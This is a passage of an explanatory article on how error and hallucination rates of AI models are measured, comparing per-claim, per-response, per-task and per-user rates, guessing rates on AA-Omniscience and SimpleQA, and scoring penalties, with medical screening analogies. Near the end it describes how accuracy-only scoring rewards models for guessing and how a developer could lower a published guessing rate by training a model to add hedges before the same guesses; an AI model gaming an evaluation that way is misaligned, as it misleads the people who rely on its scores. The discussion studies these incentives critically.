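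The term "hallucination rate" adds to the confusion. The Mashable story uses it for GPT-5.2's 5.8% figure. In the system card, OpenAI uses it for rates below 1% for the same model with browsing in each of five fields, including law and finance. Those fields cover only some of the prompts, but the gap is about what one would expect between a response error rate and a claim error rate.

### More claims in GPT-5.5

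In April 2026, OpenAI reported that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than those by GPT-5.4, but that GPT-5.5's responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. The prompts came from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI explained the difference by saying that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

The phrase "23% more likely to be factually correct" could mean several things. Taken literally, it means the share of correct claims rose by 23% of its earlier value, for example from 75% to 92%. That is impossible if more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct, because the new share would exceed 100%. The phrase could also mean that the odds of a claim being correct rose by 23%, which would lower a claim error rate of 5% to 4.1%. The most natural reading alongside "3% less often" is that the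 claim error rate fell by 23%, for example from 5% to 3.85%.

The last reading makes it possible to estimate how many more claims GPT-5.5 would need to make. OpenAI's chart reports the actual rates, but invented round numbers show the mechanism. Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response with a claim error rate of 5%, and that errors were independent:

1. GPT-5.4's response error rate is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%.
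2. A reduction of 3% brings it to 38.9%.
3. GPT-5.5's claim error rate is 3.85%, so n must satisfy 1 − 0.9615^n = 0.389.
4. Taking logarithms, n = ln(0.611)/ln(0.9615), or about 12.6 claims.

Increasing the number of claims by about a quarter therefore cancels nearly all of the improvement. With ten claims per response, the response error rate would have dropped to 32.5%, a reduction of 19%.

There may be a second reason for the small improvement on prompts this prone to errors. When nearly every response contains an error, making individual claims more accurate makes few more responses error-free. If GPT-5.4's claim error rate were 20%, its response error rate would be 89%. Cutting claim errors by 23% without adding any claims would reduce the response error rate only to 81%, a relative fall of 9%. For the fall to be only 3%, GPT-5.5 would then need to make about 12 claims per response,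 instead of 12.6.

How much better GPT-5.5 was depends on what the reader wants. In the first example, correct claims rise from 9.5 to about 12.1 per response, while false claims fall from 0.50 to 0.48. This helps someone researching a subject, who gets about a quarter more correct information with no more mistakes, but it does very little for someone who needs a response with no mistakes.

### Lesions and patients

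Radiologists face the same choice of unit because one scan can show several lesions (areas of abnormal tissue). Studies of scans for liver tumors, lung nodules and bowel polyps often report accuracy both per lesion and per patient.

False alarms in medical scans are the closest parallel to errors in a response. Software might read one scan from each of 100 healthy people and mark 30 spots as suspicious. If the spots are in 30 different people, 30% of the group may need further tests. If six people have five spots each, only 6% may need them. Both cases average 0.3 false marks per scan, so a hospital planning follow-up appointments also needs to know the percentage of patients with at least one mark.

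When a scan misses lesions, its sensitivity can look better per patient than per lesion. Suppose nine patients have one liver tumor each and a tenth has eleven. A scan finds all nine single tumors and one of the eleven. Its per-lesion sensitivity is 50%, because it found 10 of 20 tumors, but its per-patient sensitivity is 100%, because it found at least one tumor in every patient. A screening program could use the per-patient figure to decide whom to call back, but that figure would not be enough for a surgeon trying to remove every tumor from the tenth patient, because ten would remain.

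The per-lesion figure also has a weakness, because the tenth patient has more than half of the tumors and so dominates the result. If the software misses a patient's tumor but marks a harmless spot elsewhere in the liver, a simple per-patient count records a correct positive result. Matching each mark to a lesion reveals two errors, the missed tumor and the false mark.

Radiologists use both figures because they inform different decisions, and the same is true for text. A company deciding whether staff may send a model's answers to customers without reading them needs the response error rate. An editor who will correct every answer also needs to know how many claims to check and how many are likely to be false.

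OpenAI's more recent hallucination tests provide less of this information. For GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI measured whether a response in a user-flagged conversation contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged. The first measure is clearer than the old response error rate because it has no severity rule. But neither is a claim error rate, so an improvement could come from more accurate claims or from fewer claims.

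OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. Sol's answers to the health questions in HealthBench averaged 1,764 characters, compared with 2,313 for GPT-5.5. If Sol's answers to the flagged conversations were shorter by a similar amount, they probably contained fewer claims. The response error rate could then have fallen slightly even if each claim was no more likely to be true.

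## Errors per task, per conversation and per user

Many people use a model for work that takes dozens of responses, such as a market report or a set of accounts, and care mainly about whether the finished work is right. The task error rate counts only errors in the final result, so it depends on what happens to each mistake along the way. A wrong figure from an early step may spread into later calculations, or it may never reach the final result because the model or a reviewer corrects it or deletes the paragraph it was in.

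### From steps to a finished task

Suppose a task takes N responses, and each contains an error with probability q. Let c be the share of those errors that someone corrects or discards before the end. Each response then puts an error into the result with probability q(1 − c). If errors and corrections are all independent, the formula for claims in a response also works for responses in a task:

Task error rate = 1 − (1 − q(1 − c))^N

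If 2% of responses contain an error and each task takes 50 responses, 64% of tasks contain at least one error (1 − 0.98^50). If the model or a reviewer catches nine in ten errors, 0.2% of responses contain an uncaught error, and so do about 10% of tasks (1 − 0.998^50).

| Share of errors caught | 10 responses | 50 responses | 200 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 50% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
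| 90% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

The task error rate also depends on how the missed errors are spread across tasks. A reviewer who fixes every error in nine tasks out of ten and never opens the tenth also catches about nine in ten errors, but the task error rate is then 6% instead of 10%, because all the missed errors are in the unopened tasks.

Very long tasks require an extremely low rate of uncorrected errors. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without one, a system must average no more than about 0.7 per million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million steps without an uncorrected error by dividing the work into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way.

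### How often agents recover

The share of errors caught varies widely. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They counted any wrong decision that led away from a solution, so false facts are only some of the mistakes. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. The figure was 72% in software engineering but 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback: a failing test reveals a programming mistake and a passing one confirms the fix, while agents operating a computer often noticed a mistake but could not tell how to fix it.

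Mistakes also clustered. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. At those rates, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If mistakes were independent, 75% of runs of average length (28 steps) would contain at least one, but with this clustering about 57% would. Some of the clustering may come from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to go wrong, rather than from one mistake causing the next.

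Smaller models may recover much less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of multi-turn tasks. A grading model found errors in 79% of the runs on one set and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later corrected about 19% of its wrong steps, but corrected every error in only 14% of the runs with errors. If c were 19% in the 50-response example, the task error rate would be 56%.

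Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs and look for the point where each went wrong. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch errors in general, but it suggests that many failed agents already had the information they needed.

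How quickly an agent recovers also matters. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without any recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% of runs are clean. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why correcting an error early helps more than correcting it late.

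### Conversations

Error rates can be reported per conversation, as the share of conversations with at least one faulty response. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had annotators check 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two responses. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of responses and 40.8% of conversations. Both responses were faulty in 88 conversations, more than double the 39 expected if errors were independent, so fewer conversations were affected than the 52.9% that independence predicts. The 31.4% and 40.8% include responses that ignored the question or were inconsistent. About 20% of responses (157 of 800) conflicted with facts.

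Newer tests use harder questions and longer conversations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite sources. In the first three fields, graders sampled up to five claims from each response and counted a claim as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. A true claim with a bad citation therefore counted as an error. In programming, they judged each response as a whole.

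For Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the hallucination rate was 29.2% of claims in medicine and 29.0% of responses in programming. These similar figures imply very different rates per conversation. If errors were independent, a conversation of three responses with five medical claims each would have a 99% chance of containing at least one hallucination, compared with 64% for a conversation of three programming responses. Fan and colleagues average all four fields into a figure of 30.2%, which has no clear unit.

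The error rate also changed during the conversation, which the formula above does not allow for. It rose in later turns in law, research and medicine, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first responses came up again later. It fell in programming, apparently because users' requests became narrower. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) found that most models did worse on most measures in multi-turn conversations than on single questions, but noted that wordier answers may have diluted the errors, which can hide a decline in accuracy.

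Error rates measured with simulated users may also be too low. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports hallucinations per conversation and per utterance, and both rates were higher with human users than with simulated ones. However, the human users marked the errors in their own conversations, while other people marked those in the simulated conversations, so some of the difference may come from who marked the errors.

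### Long research reports

"Deep research" agents search the web and write long reports with citations. Evaluators usually grade these reports in small units, but they choose different ones. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) counts pairs of a claim and a source, so a claim with three citations counts three times. *DEER* (2025) also checks claims that have no citation of their own, which many citation checkers leave out of the denominator. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) labels each statement right, wrong or unknown.

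In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report stated that a UK investigation into Amazon closed in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as November 3. Another correctly reported that Synopsys was buying the software company Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that had never existed. Both claims count as unverifiable, but only the Amazon claim is a factual error.

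The share of reports with at least one error is rarely useful at this length. With 100 claims per report and independent errors, more than 99% of reports contain an error whether 5% or 10% of claims are false, so the measure barely distinguishes between those two error rates. The number of false claims per report is more informative, but measuring it takes a lot of work. *DeepFact* (2026) notes that some claims could take hours to check, even for a specialist working slightly outside their own field.

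### Success on every attempt

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and report three figures: the average success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes at least once in k attempts (pass@k), and the share it completes on all k attempts (pass^k). Completing a task usually means passing every check on it, so a failure is not necessarily a factual error.

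*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each of its auditing tasks eight times. The last column below shows what the all-eight figure would be if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

| Model | Average success | Success on all eight | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | under 0.1% |
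| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | under 0.1% |

Opus 5.5 passed 44% of tasks every time, 43% only some of the time, and 13% never. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average, but GLM-5.2 had some tasks it passed every time and Kimi K3 had none.

The 44% is the chance that Opus 5.5 succeeds on all eight attempts at one randomly chosen task. The chance that it completes eight different randomly chosen tasks, attempting each once, is 0.69^8, or about 5%. A company that repeats one audit every month needs the all-attempts figure, while an accountant who gives the model a different job each time can use the average.

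Models can rank differently depending on how success is measured. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3 had the highest share of tasks with at least one success (94%), but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 18% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on success in all 20 attempts.

A small number of runs gives a poor estimate of the chance that an agent will succeed k times in a row on a single task. The usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the n available, in which every run succeeded. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, and the estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure. With nine successes, the estimate would be 20%, and with ten it would be 100%. If the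 agent's true success rate were 80%, the actual chance would be 17%. Averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps between estimates. *Bank-World* (2026) adds that the figure predicts future attempts only if they are independent and the agent's setup stays the same.

### Ten years of mammograms

Breast cancer screening shows how a modest error rate per test adds up for one person. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) analyzed nearly three million mammograms from about 900,000 US women. They counted a false alarm when a radiologist called a woman back for more tests but she was not diagnosed with cancer within a year or before her next screening.

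| Screening | False alarms per exam | At least one in ten years | Ten-year figure if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year, 3D | 6.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Every year, standard digital | 8.2% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Every two years, 3D | 8.5% | 35.7% | 35.9% |
| Every two years, standard digital | 9.5% | 38.1% | 39.3% |

Screening every two years has a higher error rate per exam than annual screening, but a lower rate per woman over ten years because she has five exams instead of ten. A radiology department planning its week needs the rate per exam, while a woman deciding how often to be screened needs the ten-year rate.

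The ten-year figures come from a statistical model, since the data covered only about three exams per woman on average. They are close to what independent exam results would give, but risk varies widely between women. With yearly 3D screening, the ten-year chance for women in their forties was 31% for those with the least dense breast tissue and 67% for those with the densest. An AI model's average error rate per user could hide similar differences between people who ask easy questions and people who ask hard ones.

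### Doses, days and admissions

Hospitals have measured medication errors with many denominators. Kazemi, Fors and colleagues (2010), in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, compared two ways of entering prescriptions into a computer in an Iranian ward for newborns. In one period doctors typed the orders, and in the other nurses typed them and doctors signed them off. These are the errors that reached patients:

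| Share with at least one error | Doctors typed | Nurses typed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered medications | 12.8% | 7.6% | 40% |
| Days on a given medication | 14.4% | 8.6% | 40% |
| Orders (often several medications) | 22.7% | 14.5% | 36% |
| Patient-days | 24.5% | 15.0% | 39% |
| Patients | 62% | 47% | 24% |

The rate for a single period ranges from 12.8% to 62%, depending on the denominator. The reduction is nearly the same in the first four rows, so the choice among those units hardly affects the comparison. The reduction is smaller per patient, because a baby with one error counts the same as a baby with three.

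The study also separates errors made from errors that reached a patient. Errors made, including those that software warnings or staff caught in time, fell only from 17.8% to 16.2% of ordered medications. The share caught rose from 28% to 53%, mainly because doctors followed more of the warnings. Most of the improvement therefore came from catching more errors, so a count of errors made would have left out most of it.

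Rates per day or per stay can also exceed one. The Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) estimated about one error per patient per day, assuming ten doses a day and using a US study in which 11% of doses given in hospitals and nursing homes were wrong. *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* (Jennane, Madani and colleagues, 2011) reported 492 errors, or 10 per 100 orders, 967 per 1,000 patient-days and 780 per 100 admissions. The last figure is an average of 7.8 errors per admission and does not show how many patients had an error. Only eight of the errors injured a patient.

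Researchers who combine such studies have to keep their units separate. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, pooled 61 studies and found errors in 28% of prescriptions, 32% of administered doses and 54% of patients. They warn against comparing these three rates directly.

### Totals, rates per user and tasks of unequal length

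A low error rate per response can still produce a large total. One error per 100,000 responses is 10,000 errors in a billion responses. A regulator or public health agency needs the total when it has to deal with the consequences, for instance of errors about drug doses. The total is a poor measure of the model's quality, because it doubles when use doubles. A developer that publishes the total should also publish the number of responses.

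A rate per user needs a time period, like the ten years of screening. At one error per 100,000 responses, someone who reads 20 responses a day has about a 7% chance of meeting an error within a year, and someone who reads one a day has a 0.4% chance. The rate per user is the useful figure for individuals, and for schools or employers deciding what to tell their people.

The task error rate suits a buyer who wants to hand over a whole task, but it is hard to compare when tasks differ in length. If 0.2% of responses pass on an error, the task error rate is about 1% for tasks of five responses and about 10% for tasks of 50. If customers started giving a model longer tasks, its task error rate would rise even if the model had not changed.

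Dividing by steps instead does not fully solve the problem, because the number of steps depends partly on the agent. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Suppose one agent finishes a job in 20 steps with two errors, and another takes 80 steps to finish the same job and makes four errors. The second agent makes twice as many errors, but its error rate per step is 5% instead of 10%. A fair comparison gives both agents the same tasks and reports results separately for short and long ones. Task length is measured by something the agents cannot affect, such as how long the task takes a skilled person.

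## Questions the model declines to answer

A model can avoid a factual error by replying that it does not know. Tests with short questions that each have a single right answer, such as SimpleQA, show how often this happens, because nearly every reply is right, wrong or an abstention. The counts of these three outcomes give four different fractions, and published work has called three of those fractions the "hallucination rate".

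### Four fractions from three counts

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. The table shows each fraction calculated from OpenAI's SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on 52% of the questions, and the older o4-mini, which abstained on 1%.

| Fraction | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
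| Accuracy | c/(c + i + a) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers over all questions | i/(c + i + a) | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate among answers given | i/(c + i) | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Guessing rate | i/(i + a) | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. For every hundred questions it gets two more right than the newer model, and 49 more wrong.

The other three fractions all favor gpt-5-thinking-mini, by different margins. It makes about a third as many errors per question as o4-mini, but its error rate among answers given is only 29% lower because it answers about half as many questions. Someone sending a thousand questions to a model can use errors per question to predict how many false answers will come back, while someone judging a single answer needs the error rate among answers given. The guessing rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead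 of abstaining when it doesn't produce the right one. In those cases, o4-mini almost always gives a wrong answer, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains two times in three.

The "hallucination rate" of gpt-5-thinking-mini is 26% by the definition in OpenAI's system card, 54% by Bang and colleagues' definition, and 33% by that of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which uses the term for the guessing rate.

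### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis publishes guessing rates from a test called AA-Omniscience. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. Models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. Their instructions state that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

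A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question on the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it is not certain without checking a source, the reply counts as not attempted.

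With p for the number of partly correct answers, the three published scores are:

Accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero when it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but add that no model came close to abstaining on every question, since all of them attempted at least 42%.

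Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grading model and renamed the index "Net Score". The formulas are the same, but most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

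### From a guessing rate to a share of wrong answers

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% at "xhigh", its highest setting for reasoning effort. These figures are from the original version of the test. They convert as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 did not give a correct answer to 43% of the questions.
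2. It gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, which is 37% of all questions.
3. Its index was therefore about 57 − 37 = 20.
4. The remaining 6% were partly correct or unanswered.
5. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, 37/94, or 39%, were wrong.

A reader who took the 86% as the share of GPT-5.5's answers that are false would get a figure more than twice the true one. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its guessing rate multiplied by one minus its accuracy, so that share cannot be calculated from the guessing rate alone.

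If a model's accuracy isn't reported, it can be calculated from the net score and the guessing rate. If A is the accuracy, h the guessing rate and N the net score divided by 100, then N = A − h(1 − A), so A = (N + h)/(1 + h). In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate (h) of 11%, so its accuracy was 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. The table gives accuracies calculated the same way for the next two models. The 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon.

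| Model (effort setting) | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong over all questions | Error rate among answers given | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |

The error rates among answers given exclude partly correct answers, whose number cannot be calculated from the headline scores. Counting them as answers would make the rates somewhat lower.

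Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers of the three and also the most wrong ones. It gave a full answer, right or wrong, to 90% of the questions, compared with only about 63% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model can have a low guessing rate and still know rather little. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest guessing rate of any model on the page, 4%, but it was not among the top three on net score, so it scored 46 at most, and its accuracy cannot have been much above 48%.

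### Answering as a diagnostic test

The medical two-by-two table fits these counts if answering is the positive result and knowing the answer is the condition.

| | Model knows the answer | Model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answers** | Right answer (true positive) | Wrong answer (false positive) |
| **Model abstains** | Known answer withheld (false negative) | Justified abstention (true negative) |

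The guessing rate is the share of questions the model answered out of all those it could not answer correctly. In diagnostic testing terms, it resembles the false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. The error rate among answers given is one minus the positive predictive value, and k, the share of questions the model can answer correctly, corresponds to prevalence.

Suppose that a model answers every question it knows. Right answers make up k of all questions. The model guesses wrongly on a share h of the others, which adds h(1 − k) wrong answers. Dividing the wrong answers by all the answers gives:

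Error rate among answers given = h(1 − k)/(k + h(1 − k))

| Guessing rate h | 20% known | 60% known | 95% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 78% | 38% | 4.5% |

A model that guesses at half of what it does not know gets two out of three answers wrong when it knows a fifth of the material, and about one in forty wrong when it knows nearly all of it. The difficulty of the questions can matter more than the guessing rate. A model that guesses at 90% of what it does not know gets 4.5% of its answers wrong on easy questions, while one that guesses at only 10% gets 29% wrong on very hard ones. AA-Omniscience is hard by design, so its error rates among answers given are a poor guide to error rates on everyday questions.

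Two models can also rank in opposite orders on the two rates. In Jackson and colleagues' results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a guessing rate of 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36%, and its guessing rate was 48% according to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Although Haiku guessed far less often, about 58% of its full answers were wrong, compared with about 46% for Opus, because Haiku had so few right answers. A buyer who chose Haiku for its low "hallucination rate" would have received a higher proportion of false answers.

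The guessing rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its guessing rate is 25/50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 65 right and 25 wrong, but its guessing rate rises to 25/35, or 71%. The error rate among answers given falls from 33% to 28%, which better reflects the improvement.

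This affects the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, which gives 10% of its weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to one minus the guessing rate. At the rounded figures above, Fable 5.1 gets about 8.36 points from these two parts. If it had correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all from those it left unanswered, it would get about 8.35. The loss is tiny, but a ranking should not lower a model's score for giving more correct answers.

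A falling guessing rate is easier to interpret when accuracy has not dropped. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. The rise in accuracy made the denominator smaller, so the number of wrong answers must have fallen by more than 45%, the relative drop in the guessing rate.

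### Known answers that the model withholds

The comparison with medicine does not hold for the lower left cell of the table. When a model abstains, the grader cannot tell whether the model could have answered correctly. The same count therefore includes both justified abstentions and abstentions on questions the model could have answered, so nobody can calculate sensitivity, which is the share of questions the model could answer correctly that it does answer. Medical researchers have a similar problem when only people who test positive have a biopsy, because they then never find the cases that the test missed.

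An evaluator can get around this by running the test again and telling the model to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, did this with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
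| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini when the prompt contained only the question, but GPT-5-mini was more accurate when both models had to guess. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that requirement therefore came from declining more questions, not from having less knowledge.

If GPT-5-mini knew every answer it got right when told to guess, it knew 21.8% of the answers and gave 73% of those (16.0/21.8) without being told to guess. This assumption probably overstates how much it withheld, since some of the extra right answers must have been lucky guesses. Only about one in eleven of the answers it added when told to guess was right, so the model was mostly correct to abstain. Accounting for the withheld answers raises its false positive rate only from 25% to 27%. The correction would be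 larger for a model that often declines to give answers it knows.

Whether a model knows an answer is also less definite than whether a patient has a disease. A model may answer correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, and scoring only one attempt counts a lucky guess as knowledge.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Most tests of AI models report accuracy, which does not penalize wrong guesses. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring. In the 2025 paper that accompanied its SimpleQA figures, OpenAI compared two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when uncertain and one that always guesses. The second scores higher. Developers choose and tune their models by such scores, and the paper argues that this ends up selecting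 for guessing.

In the 2026 version of this work, published in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues review ten widely used evaluations. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it may give less for that than for a fair answer containing factual errors. Adding a few specialized hallucination tests would not remove this incentive to guess, so they call for changing how the main tests are scored.

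The change is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention zero, so the average score from answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and answering is worthwhile, only when p(1 + L) > L, or:

p > L/(1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, as in the AA-Omniscience index, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. An examiner can produce the same thresholds without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

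Many exams for people have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add that the examiner should state the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then guess when the penalty is small and decline to answer when it is large, as a student would. Artificial Analysis tells models that a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but not how much worse.

To test the effect on developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way of reducing errors on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, then compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting each model's score with a one-point penalty from its accuracy:

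| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Wrong over all questions, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, and it raises the other three models' scores too.

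Stating the penalty helped even without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the one-point penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models followed the threshold rule poorly. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Their answers were much less likely to be right than the rule required, which shows that the models were still overconfident despite the stated penalty.

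Kalai and colleagues also report that with open rubrics the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless when the penalty is zero, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, and accuracy rose by one or two points. This shows that a second answer is useful under either scoring rule, but it is not evidence that abstaining can raise accuracy.

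### Who sets the penalty

The penalty for a wrong answer is the number of right answers it cancels out, and no measurement can determine what that number should be. Kalai and colleagues accept this, noting that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. The choice of penalty can change which model ranks first. The table below shows scores per hundred questions for the three leading models on AA-Omniscience v1.1 under different penalties.

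| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 65 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 48 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 13 | 2 |

Jackson and colleagues suggest a milder penalty of half a point for a future version, which would leave the three models almost level. Any smaller penalty puts Fable 5.1 first, and any much larger one puts Gemini 4 Carbon first. The rescoring assumes that the models would give the same answers at any penalty, though they might abstain more if told that a mistake loses three points.

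An open rubric is better than a hidden one because it makes the examiner's choice visible, but it also makes the test less like ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues note that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A score under a stated penalty shows whether a model can adjust its caution on request, but not how cautious it is when someone simply asks a question. A hospital or law firm buying access for its staff needs to know both.

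Publishers can print the shares of questions answered correctly, partly correctly, wrongly and not at all. Readers can then calculate all four fractions and apply whatever penalty suits their work, rather than all having to use the same one.

### Answers that come with a hedge

Even those counts depend on separating answers from abstentions, and many replies have elements of both. Artificial Analysis gives its grading model an example about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. The sample reply is that the model does not know, but that the person could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct grade is "not attempted", although the reply includes the right name.

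The same rule would give the same grade to a reply with two wrong names. A developer could therefore lower a model's guessing rate by training it to put "I'm not aware of the answer, but" before the guesses it already makes. Readers who took the hedge seriously would be better off, but those who skipped it would form as many false beliefs as before, even though the published rate had improved.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, collects a numerical confidence from the model with each answer, which avoids the problem of interpreting phrases. Its calibration error measures how far the stated confidence is from the actual share of right answers. Calibration error cannot replace an error rate, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would have a calibration error of zero.

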